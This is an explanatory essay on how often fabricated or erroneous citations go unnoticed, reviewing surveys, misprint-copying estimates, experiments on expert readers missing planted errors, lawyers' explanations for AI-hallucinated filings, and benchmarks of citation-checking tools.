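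Among authors, 41.5% admit to having pasted in a reference entry without checking it, though two thirds of them say they do it rarely. Of those who use AI, 86.7% say they always verify a reference it gives them. Xu and colleagues suspect that people exaggerate how careful they are, which seems likely, but both answers could be true. Someone could check every reference a chatbot suggests and still paste in an unchecked one from Google Scholar, where 73% of authors mainly get their reference details.

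The researchers also asked what people do about a suspicious reference in a published paper. People could choose more than one answer, so the results are shares of answers, not of respondents. No open action was involved in 44.4% of the answers, and 40 of those 48 answers were to verify the reference privately and take no action. Some readers may therefore have found fakes in print and told nobody.

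Researchers also kept quiet about citation errors before chatbots. In *Literature practices*, Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019) surveyed 112 first authors of psychology and education papers from 2016, about 27% of those they contacted. Half felt that a colleague had cited them inaccurately at some point, but fewer than one in five of those who answered a follow-up question had told the colleague.

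In the same survey, 77% hadn't read all their sources in full, and 32% had relied on another work's account of a source. Times Higher Education's *Academics cite work ‘they don’t know particularly well’* (2018) describes similar findings by academics at Harvard and Chicago. Partial reading does little to help fake references survive, because someone who reads only the abstract still learns that the paper exists. Second-hand citation is riskier, since the author may never try to find the original.

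### How copied misprints show who consulted the source

Copied misprints provide evidence of checking habits that doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty, as questionnaires do. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury used these misprints to estimate how many scientists read the papers they cite. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations in a large index. Of these, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times.

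The simplest version of their estimate has three steps.

1. If 45 people made the original misprints, the other 151 citations repeated them. Each misprint was therefore copied about 3.4 times on average.
2. People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so they should copy correct references just as often. Each reference taken from the original paper should also have about 3.4 copies.
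3. For every author who consulted the original, about 3.4 didn't. The share who did is 1/(1 + 3.4), or about 23%.

With T misprints in total, D of them distinct, this becomes

R = D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

R is the share of citing authors who consulted the original. The estimate assumes that everyone who made a new misprint had done so, which is too generous, because people also make mistakes while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author finds the paper in someone else's reference list. The author consults the original with probability R and otherwise copies the reference, and is equally likely to make a new misprint either way. With N citations in total, the model gives

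R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) ≈ 0.22

A further correction for the limited number of citations lowers this to 17%. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) applied the method to 12 well-known papers, and the formula gave values from 11% to 58%. When they assumed one value for all 12, simulations gave a median of 18% and a 95% probability that the true value was below 34%.

### Objections to the estimate

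One objection is that people could make the same misprint by chance. The 2002 paper says there are 10,000 ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong, but the correct number is 36 (nine wrong digits for each of four positions). The statistician Quentin Burrell later complained of "elementary, yet crucial" arithmetic mistakes, and this may be one he had in mind. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that a typical reference has more than 50 likely misprints. If each were equally likely, about four of the 196 authors would have made the most common one by chance, but 78 authors made it.

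The index also introduced errors. In *Read before you cite!*, a mailing-list post named after the paper, Stegmann (2002) identified the most common misprint as page 118 instead of 1181. He opened five papers that the index listed with this misprint, and three had cited the page correctly. Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 citations that were misprinted in the index, and 16 were correct in the original articles. These errors weaken the estimate but probably don't overturn it. Even without the misprint that appeared 78 times, the simple formula gives 44/118, or 37%.

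Shared databases would make the method harder to use today. For example, Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in 16 papers, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

The most serious objection is that an author can copy a reference to a paper they have read. Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science* points out that people often read a paper and later look up its details elsewhere. Garfield (2007), who founded the index that Simkin and Roychowdhury used, makes the same point in *A mathematical theory of citing*. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that someone with the paper at hand has little reason to copy, but concede that they can't prove copiers hadn't read it. ORI (2003), a newsletter from the US government's research integrity office, mentions a physicist who studied citation statistics and estimated that 50% of citers read the papers they cite.

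The objection matters less for fabricated references. Simkin and Roychowdhury count anyone who took the reference from the original or a trusted database as a "reader", so they measure how many people consulted a reliable source when writing the reference. An author who didn't consult one could copy a fake as easily as a misprint. Famous papers aren't typical, though, because authors more often find rarely cited papers directly. The same model suggests that about a third of citations across one large physics journal came from someone who had consulted the original.

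Altered titles may be better evidence of copying than page numbers. According to Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a 2012 editorial changed the title of a classic psychology paper from "The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results" to "An introduction to the file drawer problem". Another 21 papers repeated the new title. Nobody would invent it by chance, and anyone with the original open could have corrected it. Mindwise also describes about 400 citations to "The art of writing a scientific article", a nonexistent article used as a formatting example in a publisher's guide for authors.

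None of this shows whether people read the reference itself. Page 118 looks as believable as page 1181, so even a careful reader would miss the error without looking up the cited paper.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Medical researchers have spent decades checking whether cited papers support the claims they are cited for. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and found errors in 25.4% of the claims and serious errors in 11.9%. One paper, for instance, made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that didn't mention the condition.

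Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, expanded an earlier review of 28 studies to 46 studies and about 32,000 citations. They found errors in 16.9% of citations, including serious errors in 8.0%. The earlier review's rate was higher because many studies had counted each source only once, although papers cite the same source 1.56 times on average. Adjusting for this lowered the rate for the original 28 studies to 17.0%. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in accuracy since the 1980s.

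Serious errors of this kind are about 30 times as common as fake references are estimated to be in PubMed Central. Most of the papers had presumably passed peer review, so few reviewers seem to open the sources. Details of the reference itself are often wrong too. *Do they practice what they preach?* examined 1,200 references in business ethics journals and found that 21% had an error in the journal, title or author names.

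Invented sources also existed long before chatbots. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary".

### Lawyers' explanations

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (September 2025) uses court records to show how lawyers explained their AI errors. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. An Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline, and one in New York blamed vertigo and malware. A Texas lawyer blamed email trouble and an absent assistant, and enclosed a $480 bill for computer repairs.

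Several lawyers admitted that they hadn't checked the citations. A Florida lawyer read and finalised a paralegal's draft without reviewing the cases it cited. A New York lawyer whose husband had recently died reviewed a clerk's draft but not its citations. A Texas lawyer read his clerk's draft without examining the cases thoroughly. All three say they read a draft that contained the errors, but it's unclear from their statements whether they saw the citations and found nothing odd or skipped over them.

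A lawyer in Louisiana said she had verified her citations with an AI research tool instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. If that is true, she tried to check her citations but used the wrong source.

These explanations are a biased sample, because a lawyer who looks up a fake case and deletes it never has to explain it to a judge. Fortune (2025) argues that the lawyers who get caught are outliers. Those lawyers also have a strong reason to say their mistake was honest, and judges don't always believe them. WYSU (2026) reports that one lawyer denied using AI and said he had uploaded the wrong draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices weren't convinced and referred him for discipline.

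Counting who gets caught avoids relying on people's own excuses, but it doesn't show why they failed to check. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn identified 129 firms and government offices in 114 American cases. Half were lawyers working alone, and 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn suggests that heavy workloads and a lack of support staff contribute. This is plausible, but small firms are very common, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings they make without errors.

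### Looking without looking up

Many authors copy references without consulting the source, and few reviewers regularly click on links. But most reviewers say they at least skim the reference list, and some lawyers read the whole brief, so the evidence doesn't support the broad claim that experts don't look. Skimming may still be too quick to judge whether a reference is plausible, and a questionnaire can't show what a skimmer would notice.

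Mindwise gives an example of experts who almost certainly read the text and still missed an error. In 1986 a researcher published a test of whether psychologists understood statistical significance. The test gave 18 degrees of freedom for a comparison of two groups of 20 people each. The correct number is 38, the total number of people minus two. Four later publications on statistical misunderstandings reprinted the scenario with small changes to the wording but the same error, which their writers could have corrected without looking anything up.

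This is a single case, which Mindwise chose because it was embarrassing. Surveys can't measure how common such cases are, because people who believe a false detail don't know they have anything to report.

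## Experiments on what expert readers notice

Researchers can plant an error in a text and count the readers who miss it, without relying on the readers' memory or honesty. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that involved hiding fabricated references in a paper or brief and recording which ones human expert reviewers flagged. Researchers have instead planted made-up studies, methodological flaws, bad medical advice and wrong names.

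### Planted errors in research papers

The experiment closest to peer review took place at a 2023 conference on judgment and decision-making. For *Evaluating science*, Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write 20 abstracts of made-up studies, one for each subfield. Each of the 217 participating scientists reviewed an AI abstract from their own subfield along with three genuine ones. They knew that one of the four came from AI, but not which.

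The reviewers rated how likely each abstract was to be AI-generated, from 0 to 10. The made-up abstracts averaged 6.69 and the real ones 2.73. GPT-4 couldn't tell the two kinds apart when it did the same task, so the whole difference came from the human reviewers. The made-up research also scored 4.01 out of 10 for quality, against 6.88 for the real research.

Experts can therefore often recognise invented research when they know some is there. But an abstract of up to 700 words, like the fake court opinions in *Mata*, has many more parts that must fit together than a one-line reference does. The abstracts also came from GPT-3.5, an early model, given a two-line prompt, and newer models would probably write more convincing ones.

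Reviewers do worse when the errors are inside an otherwise genuine paper. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment from before language models, in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers. They sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the result as evidence that reviewers are bad at spotting flaws in how researchers run and report trials.

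Those flaws were in the part of a paper that reviewers most expect to judge. If reviewers miss two thirds of the major errors there, they probably don't do better with the reference list. The experiment also shows that a direct test with references is feasible. Suppose reviewers would catch a crude fake 50% of the time and a polished one 20% of the time. About 40 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the *BMJ* experiment had more than ten times as many for each paper.

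### Doctors who edited AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested experts on text that a language model had written. They recruited 20 primary care doctors around Baltimore and Washington, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Each doctor got 18 messages of the kind that patients send through a clinic's website, with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

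- a misspelled medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug, when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each error. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. With so few doctors, a result of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 41% to 85%.

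Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits, and may have skimmed them. But at least 65% left each error in, so for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors changed something else and kept the error. They had read at least part of the draft closely enough to improve it, which suggests that some of them saw the error and didn't recognise it.

Only five of the 20 doctors caught the missed ketoacidosis, although they didn't have to look anything up because the child's symptoms were in the message they were answering. Some doctors may have mentally corrected the misspelled medicine without changing the text, as a specialist might with "basilar ganglia", but the patient would still receive the wrong name.

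In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, fabricated references should be harder to notice, since 22% of these drafts were faulty but probably fewer than 2% of references are fake. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes by writing the replies themselves.

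*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test that gives a better idea of how much experience helps. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
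| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. They had the image in front of them, which is like a reader having the cited source open. Perhaps a lawyer who opens a case expecting to find a certain rule can also persuade themselves that it is there, though no one has tested that.

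### What law students left in their work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that shows how much invented material remains in legal work after people have finished it. In the trial, 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan each did six assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. o1-preview is a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI is a legal tool that searches case law.

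The researchers found 11 hallucinations in the assignments done with o1-preview, three in those done with Vincent and four in those done without AI. These counts come from a passage of the paper quoted in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) by vLex, which makes Vincent. If every student finished every assignment, there were 254 of each kind, so at most about 4% of the o1-preview assignments contained a hallucination. The gap between 11 and four could be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would occur about 12% of the time if the true rates were equal and the errors independent.

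The counts cover only the finished assignments, so nobody can tell how many fabrications the students caught. Perhaps o1-preview produced few, or it produced many and the students removed most of them. A trial that also saved the tools' original answers could measure what share the students caught.

LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview, which left the most fabrications, also raised the quality of four of the six assignments by about 10% to 28%, more than Vincent did. It also reports that both tools made the writing clearer and more professional, and that the researchers noticed fewer typos. The lawyer in *Mata* who read for "flow" and large grammatical errors would have found little to worry him in work like this.

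Students also do poorly when their task is to find the error. *Distinguishing fact from fiction* describes a graded assessment in which second-year economics and management students judged the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Only 20% identified the hallucination, and stronger students did so more often. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports how students say they recognise hallucinations. Slightly less than half of their comments mentioned answers that seemed inconsistent, illogical or unexpected, but a typical fabricated reference has none of these traits. One student wrote that hallucinated answers often lack clear evidence or citations, so a fabricated citation would presumably reassure that student.

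### Moses and the ark

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the problem since 1981. Most people say "two" if someone asks them how many animals of each kind Moses brought aboard the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises the original experiments, in which Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might contain an error. People who knew the right name still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. This fell to 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name, and the effect disappeared when they replaced Moses with Nixon.

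The usual explanation is that people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept a partial match. *The Moses illusion* describes two stages, a quick comparison that flags possible mismatches and a careful inspection only if something is flagged. Moses passes the first stage because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures whom God gave commands involving water. Lawyers who look up only the citations that seem off follow the same two stages, but they use a database instead of memory for the careful inspection.

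A shared surname can make the wrong person's name look right. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accepted a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke on the moon, even though they knew he was a jazz musician. Similarly, the fabricated EFL reference names Alex Wang, while the real EFL paper is by Sinong Wang.

In these experiments, "Nixon" is the closest equivalent to "Firstname Lastname", the placeholder author in one NeurIPS paper. Anyone who reads the words at all should notice either one.

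Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss the errors because they don't care enough. In their first experiment, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and "can't say" was always an option. They gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the faulty questions. In two later experiments, participants could win money for correct answers and lose it for incorrect ones, which reduced the illusion only slightly. If references work the same way, telling reviewers to read the reference list more carefully would catch crude fakes but few polished ones.

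Readers notice more of these errors when the text is harder to process, so the fluent prose of language models may make false details easier to miss. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that readers also notice more errors when errors are more common, so someone who has just read 50 sound references is less likely to notice a fake one.

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether experts overlook false details in questions about their own subject. They gave biology and history graduate students questions from both subjects, some with a false assumption, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (The forty-niners were looking for gold.) The students were supposed to watch for errors. They caught more in their own subject than in the other, and were less likely to repeat the false details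 later. But they still missed some in their own subject, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined.

The bold type makes it unlikely that the students skipped the words. This is probably the clearest evidence that people with expert knowledge can read a false detail and accept it. The result should apply fairly directly to false technical details and to well-known works attributed to the wrong author, because the reader knows the right answer but fails to use it.

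The Moses illusion is only an analogy for missing a fabricated reference to an obscure paper. In the Moses experiments, readers overlook an error even though they know the correct fact. Here, the reader has never heard of the paper, whether or not it exists, so they know nothing that the reference could contradict. If about 99% of references are real, accepting it is a reasonable guess. Readers should therefore notice fabricated references even less often than they notice the errors in the Moses experiments.

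### Claiming to know things that don't exist

A reader may also believe they recognise a fabricated work. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning studied this kind of mistake, which psychologists call overclaiming, in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). In one experiment, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. The researchers had made up three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks". They wanted to compare how expert people felt with what they knew, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*.

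People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In a second study, the effect was specific to the subject, so people who considered themselves good at biology overclaimed in biology. Warning people that some terms were invented didn't weaken the link between feeling expert and overclaiming.

The last experiment, described in *Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015), tested whether feeling knowledgeable makes people claim knowledge they don't have. The researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and were more likely to say they knew places that don't exist. Recognising several famous papers in a reference list could similarly make a reviewer feel knowledgeable about the literature, and so more willing to believe that the next title is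 familiar too. This is a guess, but models do favour famous papers when they write reference lists.

*Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) reports that people who knew more about a subject overclaimed less, while those who only believed they knew more overclaimed more. Real knowledge gave the most protection to people who also felt knowledgeable. The reader most at risk is therefore probably one who feels expert but lacks the specific knowledge, such as a senior researcher reviewing a paper just outside their speciality.

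Ticking a box to say a term is familiar takes no effort, and reviewers seldom have to say whether they know a cited paper. These experiments also used short invented terms and place names, which are easier to mistake for real ones than a full reference with authors, a journal and a year. The experiments show that recognizing a source is poor evidence that it exists, but they did not measure how often reviewers rely on that feeling of recognition.

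### False memories of typical items

Experts can also remember items from their field that they were never shown. Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007), in *The Dark Side of Expertise*, tested 40 students at Washington University in St. Louis. (This Castel is a psychologist, not the judge in *Mata*.) The students saw 11 animal names that are also names of American football teams, such as dolphins, broncos and falcons, for one second each. They also studied a control list of 11 body parts. After a ten-minute puzzle task, they wrote down all the words they could remember from each list.

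The researchers left three animals that are also team names (eagles, panthers and cardinals) off the list and counted how often people "remembered" them. They then used a football quiz to divide the students into 20 with high knowledge and 20 with low knowledge. The high-knowledge students remembered more of the animals that were on the list, but also wrote down more of the three that weren't. Both groups remembered the body parts equally well, so general memory doesn't explain the difference.

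These "experts" were just students who scored above the median on a quiz. But the paper cites similar results for baseball experts and business students. It also cites research in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses than less experienced colleagues but were worse at recalling the exact information they had used.

*The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* challenges the idea that experts have worse memories in their own field. Its experiments tested whether people could recognise images they had seen earlier. Experts were more likely to say they had seen a logo from their field, whether they had or not. Their memory for those logos was as strong as for other logos, but they couldn't tell whether a logo felt familiar from the experiment or from everyday life. When the researchers used new photographs of games instead, experts remembered those from their own field better.

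Fabricated references are more like the logos than the photographs because their parts are familiar. A machine-learning reviewer has seen the name Dan Hendrycks and the words "few-shot learning" many times, but may not remember whether the two appeared in the same reference.

*Knowing too much*, a study from University College Dublin, comes closer to the case of fabricated references because it tested whether people would remember invented events. In the experiment, 489 people ranked seven subjects, such as football, politics and science, by how much they interested them. They then read four news items about their favourite subject and four about their least favourite, and said whether they remembered the events. One item in each set was fictional. People had more memories that were accurate about their favourite subject, but also more that were false. Interest isn't the same as expertise,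 though people usually know more about what interests them.

### Knowledge that exposes a fake and familiarity that hides it

Expertise can affect how well a reader tells fakes from real items, and also how willing the reader is to accept anything at all. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures these separately. The first is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of false items that the reader flags, and F is the share of real items flagged by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A reader who can't tell the two kinds apart has a d′ of zero.

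In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, students answered "can't say" to about 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of roughly 1. If a more trusting person with the same knowledge, and so the same d′, flagged only 5% of the sound questions, they would catch about 25% of the faulty ones.

If someone reading references did equally well, and 1% of the references were fake, a reference that passed would still have about a 0.8% chance of being fake. This is probably optimistic, because most people know who built the ark, but few know whether a particular paper exists. The earlier calculation assumed that a plausibility reading flags 10% of fakes and 5% of real references, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4.

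Specific knowledge should raise d′. The graduate students caught more errors in their own subject, and people with real expertise claimed to know fewer invented terms. But general familiarity seems to make readers more trusting, as with the logos. The special master in *Lacey* knew enough law to find the brief's invented authorities persuasive, but he couldn't tell from that knowledge that *Booth v. Allstate* didn't exist.

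How much expertise helps depends on how completely the reader knows the relevant facts. A researcher may know nearly every paper on a narrow topic, but probably not on a neighbouring one. Sakai and colleagues, who checked hundreds of conference papers by hand, say that finding fabricated references manually is nearly infeasible outside one's own area. Conference reviewers often assess papers outside their area, and even papers within it cite work from other fields.

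Specialists have the best chance of spotting a fabricated citation from the author names, because models tend to attribute fabricated papers to prominent researchers, whose work specialists are more likely to know. But prominent researchers also publish the most, so hardly anyone else could be confident that a plausible title isn't theirs.

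## Tests of ways to catch fabrications

A specialist who can't remember whether a prominent researcher wrote a particular paper can look it up. A complete source check has five steps, listed roughly in order of effort.

| Step | What it catches | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the work exist? | Wholly invented citations | Real titles with false authors, years or venues |
| Do all the details belong to that work? | Partly corrupted references | Correct details with the wrong identifier |
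| Does the identifier lead there? | Borrowed and dead identifiers | False quotations |
| Are the quoted words in it? | False quotations and, if the reader notes the page, wrong pincites | Paraphrases that misstate the source |
| Does it support the claim? | Misrepresented sources | False technical details that cite nothing |

The first three steps need only a database and usually take a few minutes, while the last two need the full text. A false technical detail with no source needs another kind of check, such as repeating the steps in a bug report.

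Most fake references would fail an early step in checking. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, examines a reference to an invented review of single-session mental health treatments. The listed first author does work on such treatments, the co-authors have published with that person, the volume number fits the year, and the DOI starts like the journal's real ones. But the DOI leads nowhere, so clicking it would expose the reference as fake.

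### Does the work exist?

CiteVerifier, the program that Xu and colleagues built for their audit, uses only the title to check whether a reference exists. It sends a reference to a person if no title in its databases or on the web is more than 90% similar. In published papers, 0.4% of references failed that test, compared with about half of those that models generated.

The program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 research assistants spent about a month checking them. They checked each flagged reference at least twice, which took roughly an hour per reference in total if they worked full time. Of the flagged references, 29.2% were invalid, 51.4% were genuine, and 19.4% were websites or other non-academic sources.

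Veerbeek's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* reports an even lower share. In an audit of 136,471 articles by researchers at Dutch universities, fewer than one in ten of the references checked by hand were fabricated. The others included works from before the internet, translated titles, book chapters behind paywalls and articles that were still "forthcoming". Some had the right authors, journal, volume and pages but a quite different title. Several of the researchers responsible said that their reference software or another technical problem had caused the error.

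İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, rechecked 50 AI surveys in which a program had failed to trace 17% of references. None of the 939 untraced references was fabricated. One cause of the false alarms was a rule for extracting DOIs that also captured the text after them. İlter used the papers' source files instead of their PDFs and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. The first program had missed all 13, including nine in papers from which it had extracted no references.

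The Lancet audit's flags were much more reliable, probably because a reference was flagged only if it failed both an identifier check and a title search. According to *Fabricated citations*, the letter that reported the audit, three reviewers judged a sample of 500 entries without seeing the program's verdicts. Their agreement with one another was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

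| Audit | What people checked | Share they confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Fabricated citations* | A sample of 500 entries | 91% |
| Naddaf and Quill | The 100 most suspicious of about 4,000 publications | 65% |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 29% |
| Veerbeek | Untraceable references, in articles with at least two | Under 10% |
| İlter | 939 references | None |

A failed search is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove fabrication. A commenter on Retraction Watch tried the Google Scholar links in the Lancet letter's own reference list, and two of the ten returned no results.

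### Invented works in search indexes

A search can also return a fabricated work, because some Google Scholar entries are based only on other papers' reference lists. An author who finds a fake there may copy the reference, which raises the entry's citation count.

Xu and colleagues traced a reference in a USENIX Security 2024 paper to such an entry. The entry lists a 2018 article on using heat maps to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip. Several papers cite the article, but it isn't in the journal's archives, and the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. It may be an internal document that outsiders can't see. Wrong titles can also collect citations. A misworded title for AugMix, a real paper, has 220 citations on Google Scholar.

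The earlier calculation about source checks assumed that 2% of fakes would pass, so a reference that passed had a 0.02% chance of being fake. If a fifth of fakes had Google Scholar entries and readers checked no further, that chance would rise to about 0.2%. It would probably keep rising, because such entries have multiplied since 2024. Veerbeek's program may also have passed fakes that already had entries, because it accepted any title that closely matched one in Google Scholar.

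To avoid being misled by a fabricated citation, readers can open the cited work or find it in the journal's table of contents. Topaz's team wants indexing services to attach warnings to fake references.

### Do the details and the identifier fit?

Nine of the 13 fakes that İlter found were hybrids, which combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two had the real work's arXiv number, so a reader who followed it would have reached a paper on the right subject. Software that compared the authors flagged only two of the nine.

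Veerbeek's program had the opposite weakness. It accepted any DOI that existed without checking that the DOI's record matched the reference, so a fabricated reference with another paper's DOI would have passed.

*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (Spinellis, 2026) suggests that each paper include the official record for each DOI in its references, in machine-readable form. A program could then compare that record with the registration agency's copy and the printed reference, and list any references without a DOI for a person to check.

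Software now has to work out reference details from a PDF, and does so unevenly. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) changed one detail at a time in real references and measured how often different systems identified the error.

| Altered detail | GPT-5.5 | Claude 4.7 Opus | GPTZero | CiteTracer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 72% | 53% | 51% | 100% |
| Authors | 77% | 49% | 35% | 99% |
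| Year | 87% | 92% | 73% | 95% |
| Identifier | 96% | 97% | 33% | 100% |

The researchers who tested CiteTracer also built it, and they designed it around the same categories of error as the test. It also did well on references that conference organisers had already identified as fake, but a set of only fake references can't show how often it would wrongly flag genuine ones. In the main test, it labelled 69 of 1,015 genuine references as hallucinated.

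False alarms are the main weakness of the commercial systems tested in *CiteAudit*. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in a test set of clean database entries, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references (48%) in a set taken from actual papers. GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%. Real reference lists have abbreviations, missing details and odd formatting, so a tool's score on clean entries doesn't reliably predict how well it will do on a conference's submissions. The models also didn't reliably search the web when the researchers told them to.

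Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on the same 104 references, 33 of which were faulty.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

This is a small test, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document. RefChecker and HalRef may also be better than they look here, because RefChecker warns about minor problems as well as likely fabrications, and HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one family of conferences. But no tool caught nearly all the bad references without also flagging about half of the good ones.

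Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, put the cost of running it at about four cents a paper, so scanning all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would cost under $900. Most of the expense is the time people spend reviewing what the software flags.

Asking a chatbot to sort the flags may not save many of those hours. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit, with web search turned on. Average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model scored 56% by rejecting 94 of the 100 references. The references may have been unusually hard, and the models date from 2025.

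### Quotations and claims in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues used LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 legal excerpts, to test whether software can also check quotations and claims. A thousand of the excerpts come from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are statements, most of them wrong, by older language models about what a case decided. Of the 4,499 citations in the set, 1,107 (24.6%) contain an error.

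The best system used GPT-5. It could search CourtListener and the web, open an opinion and search its text, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. The test scored it with three measures:

- Recall is the share of the errors that the system finds.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right.
- F1 combines the two and is low if either one is low.

GPT-5 had a recall of 82.8% and a precision of 47.6%, so slightly more than half of its flags were wrong. Its F1 was

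2 × 0.476 × 0.828 / (0.476 + 0.828) = 0.605

Without the search tools, its recall was 63.1% and its precision 42.9%.

The scoring is somewhat generous. It counts flagged passages rather than citations, so two flags on the same error count twice, and a flag is right if it contains the planted error or lies inside it. Judging by the recall figures for each type of error, the system found about 255 of the 331 errors in the test portion, or 77%.

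The system caught every nonexistent case and 97.1% of the cases with mismatched names. But the researchers created the nonexistent cases by giving real citations implausible volumes or page numbers, and a language model's inventions are usually more believable. Its 84.0% recall on misrepresented cases also calls for some caution, because most of those cases come from the 300 statements by language models, 86% of which are wrong. A system that rejected all 300 would have scored well.

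Recall on wrong pincites was only 18.2%, largely because free databases lack the page numbers. These databases can also lack whole cases. The test included 129 correct citations that couldn't be found on CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 31 of them, and a weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, flagged 85. GPT-5 did better because it often kept searching. For example, one case had only a Westlaw number, and GPT-5 confirmed it by finding a court document on a university website that mentioned the number. Canada has a free national database of judgments, CanLII, so the same check there takes one search.

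Precision depends heavily on how many citations are false. If 24.6% are, these results imply that the system flags about 30% of genuine citations. Recall and that false-alarm rate should stay about the same in a more ordinary set of briefs, where fewer citations are false, but precision would fall sharply. Rough numbers for 1,000 citations follow.

| | 24.6% false | 1% false |
| --- | --- | --- |
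| False citations | 246 | 10 |
| False citations flagged | 204 | 8 |
| Genuine citations flagged | 224 | 294 |
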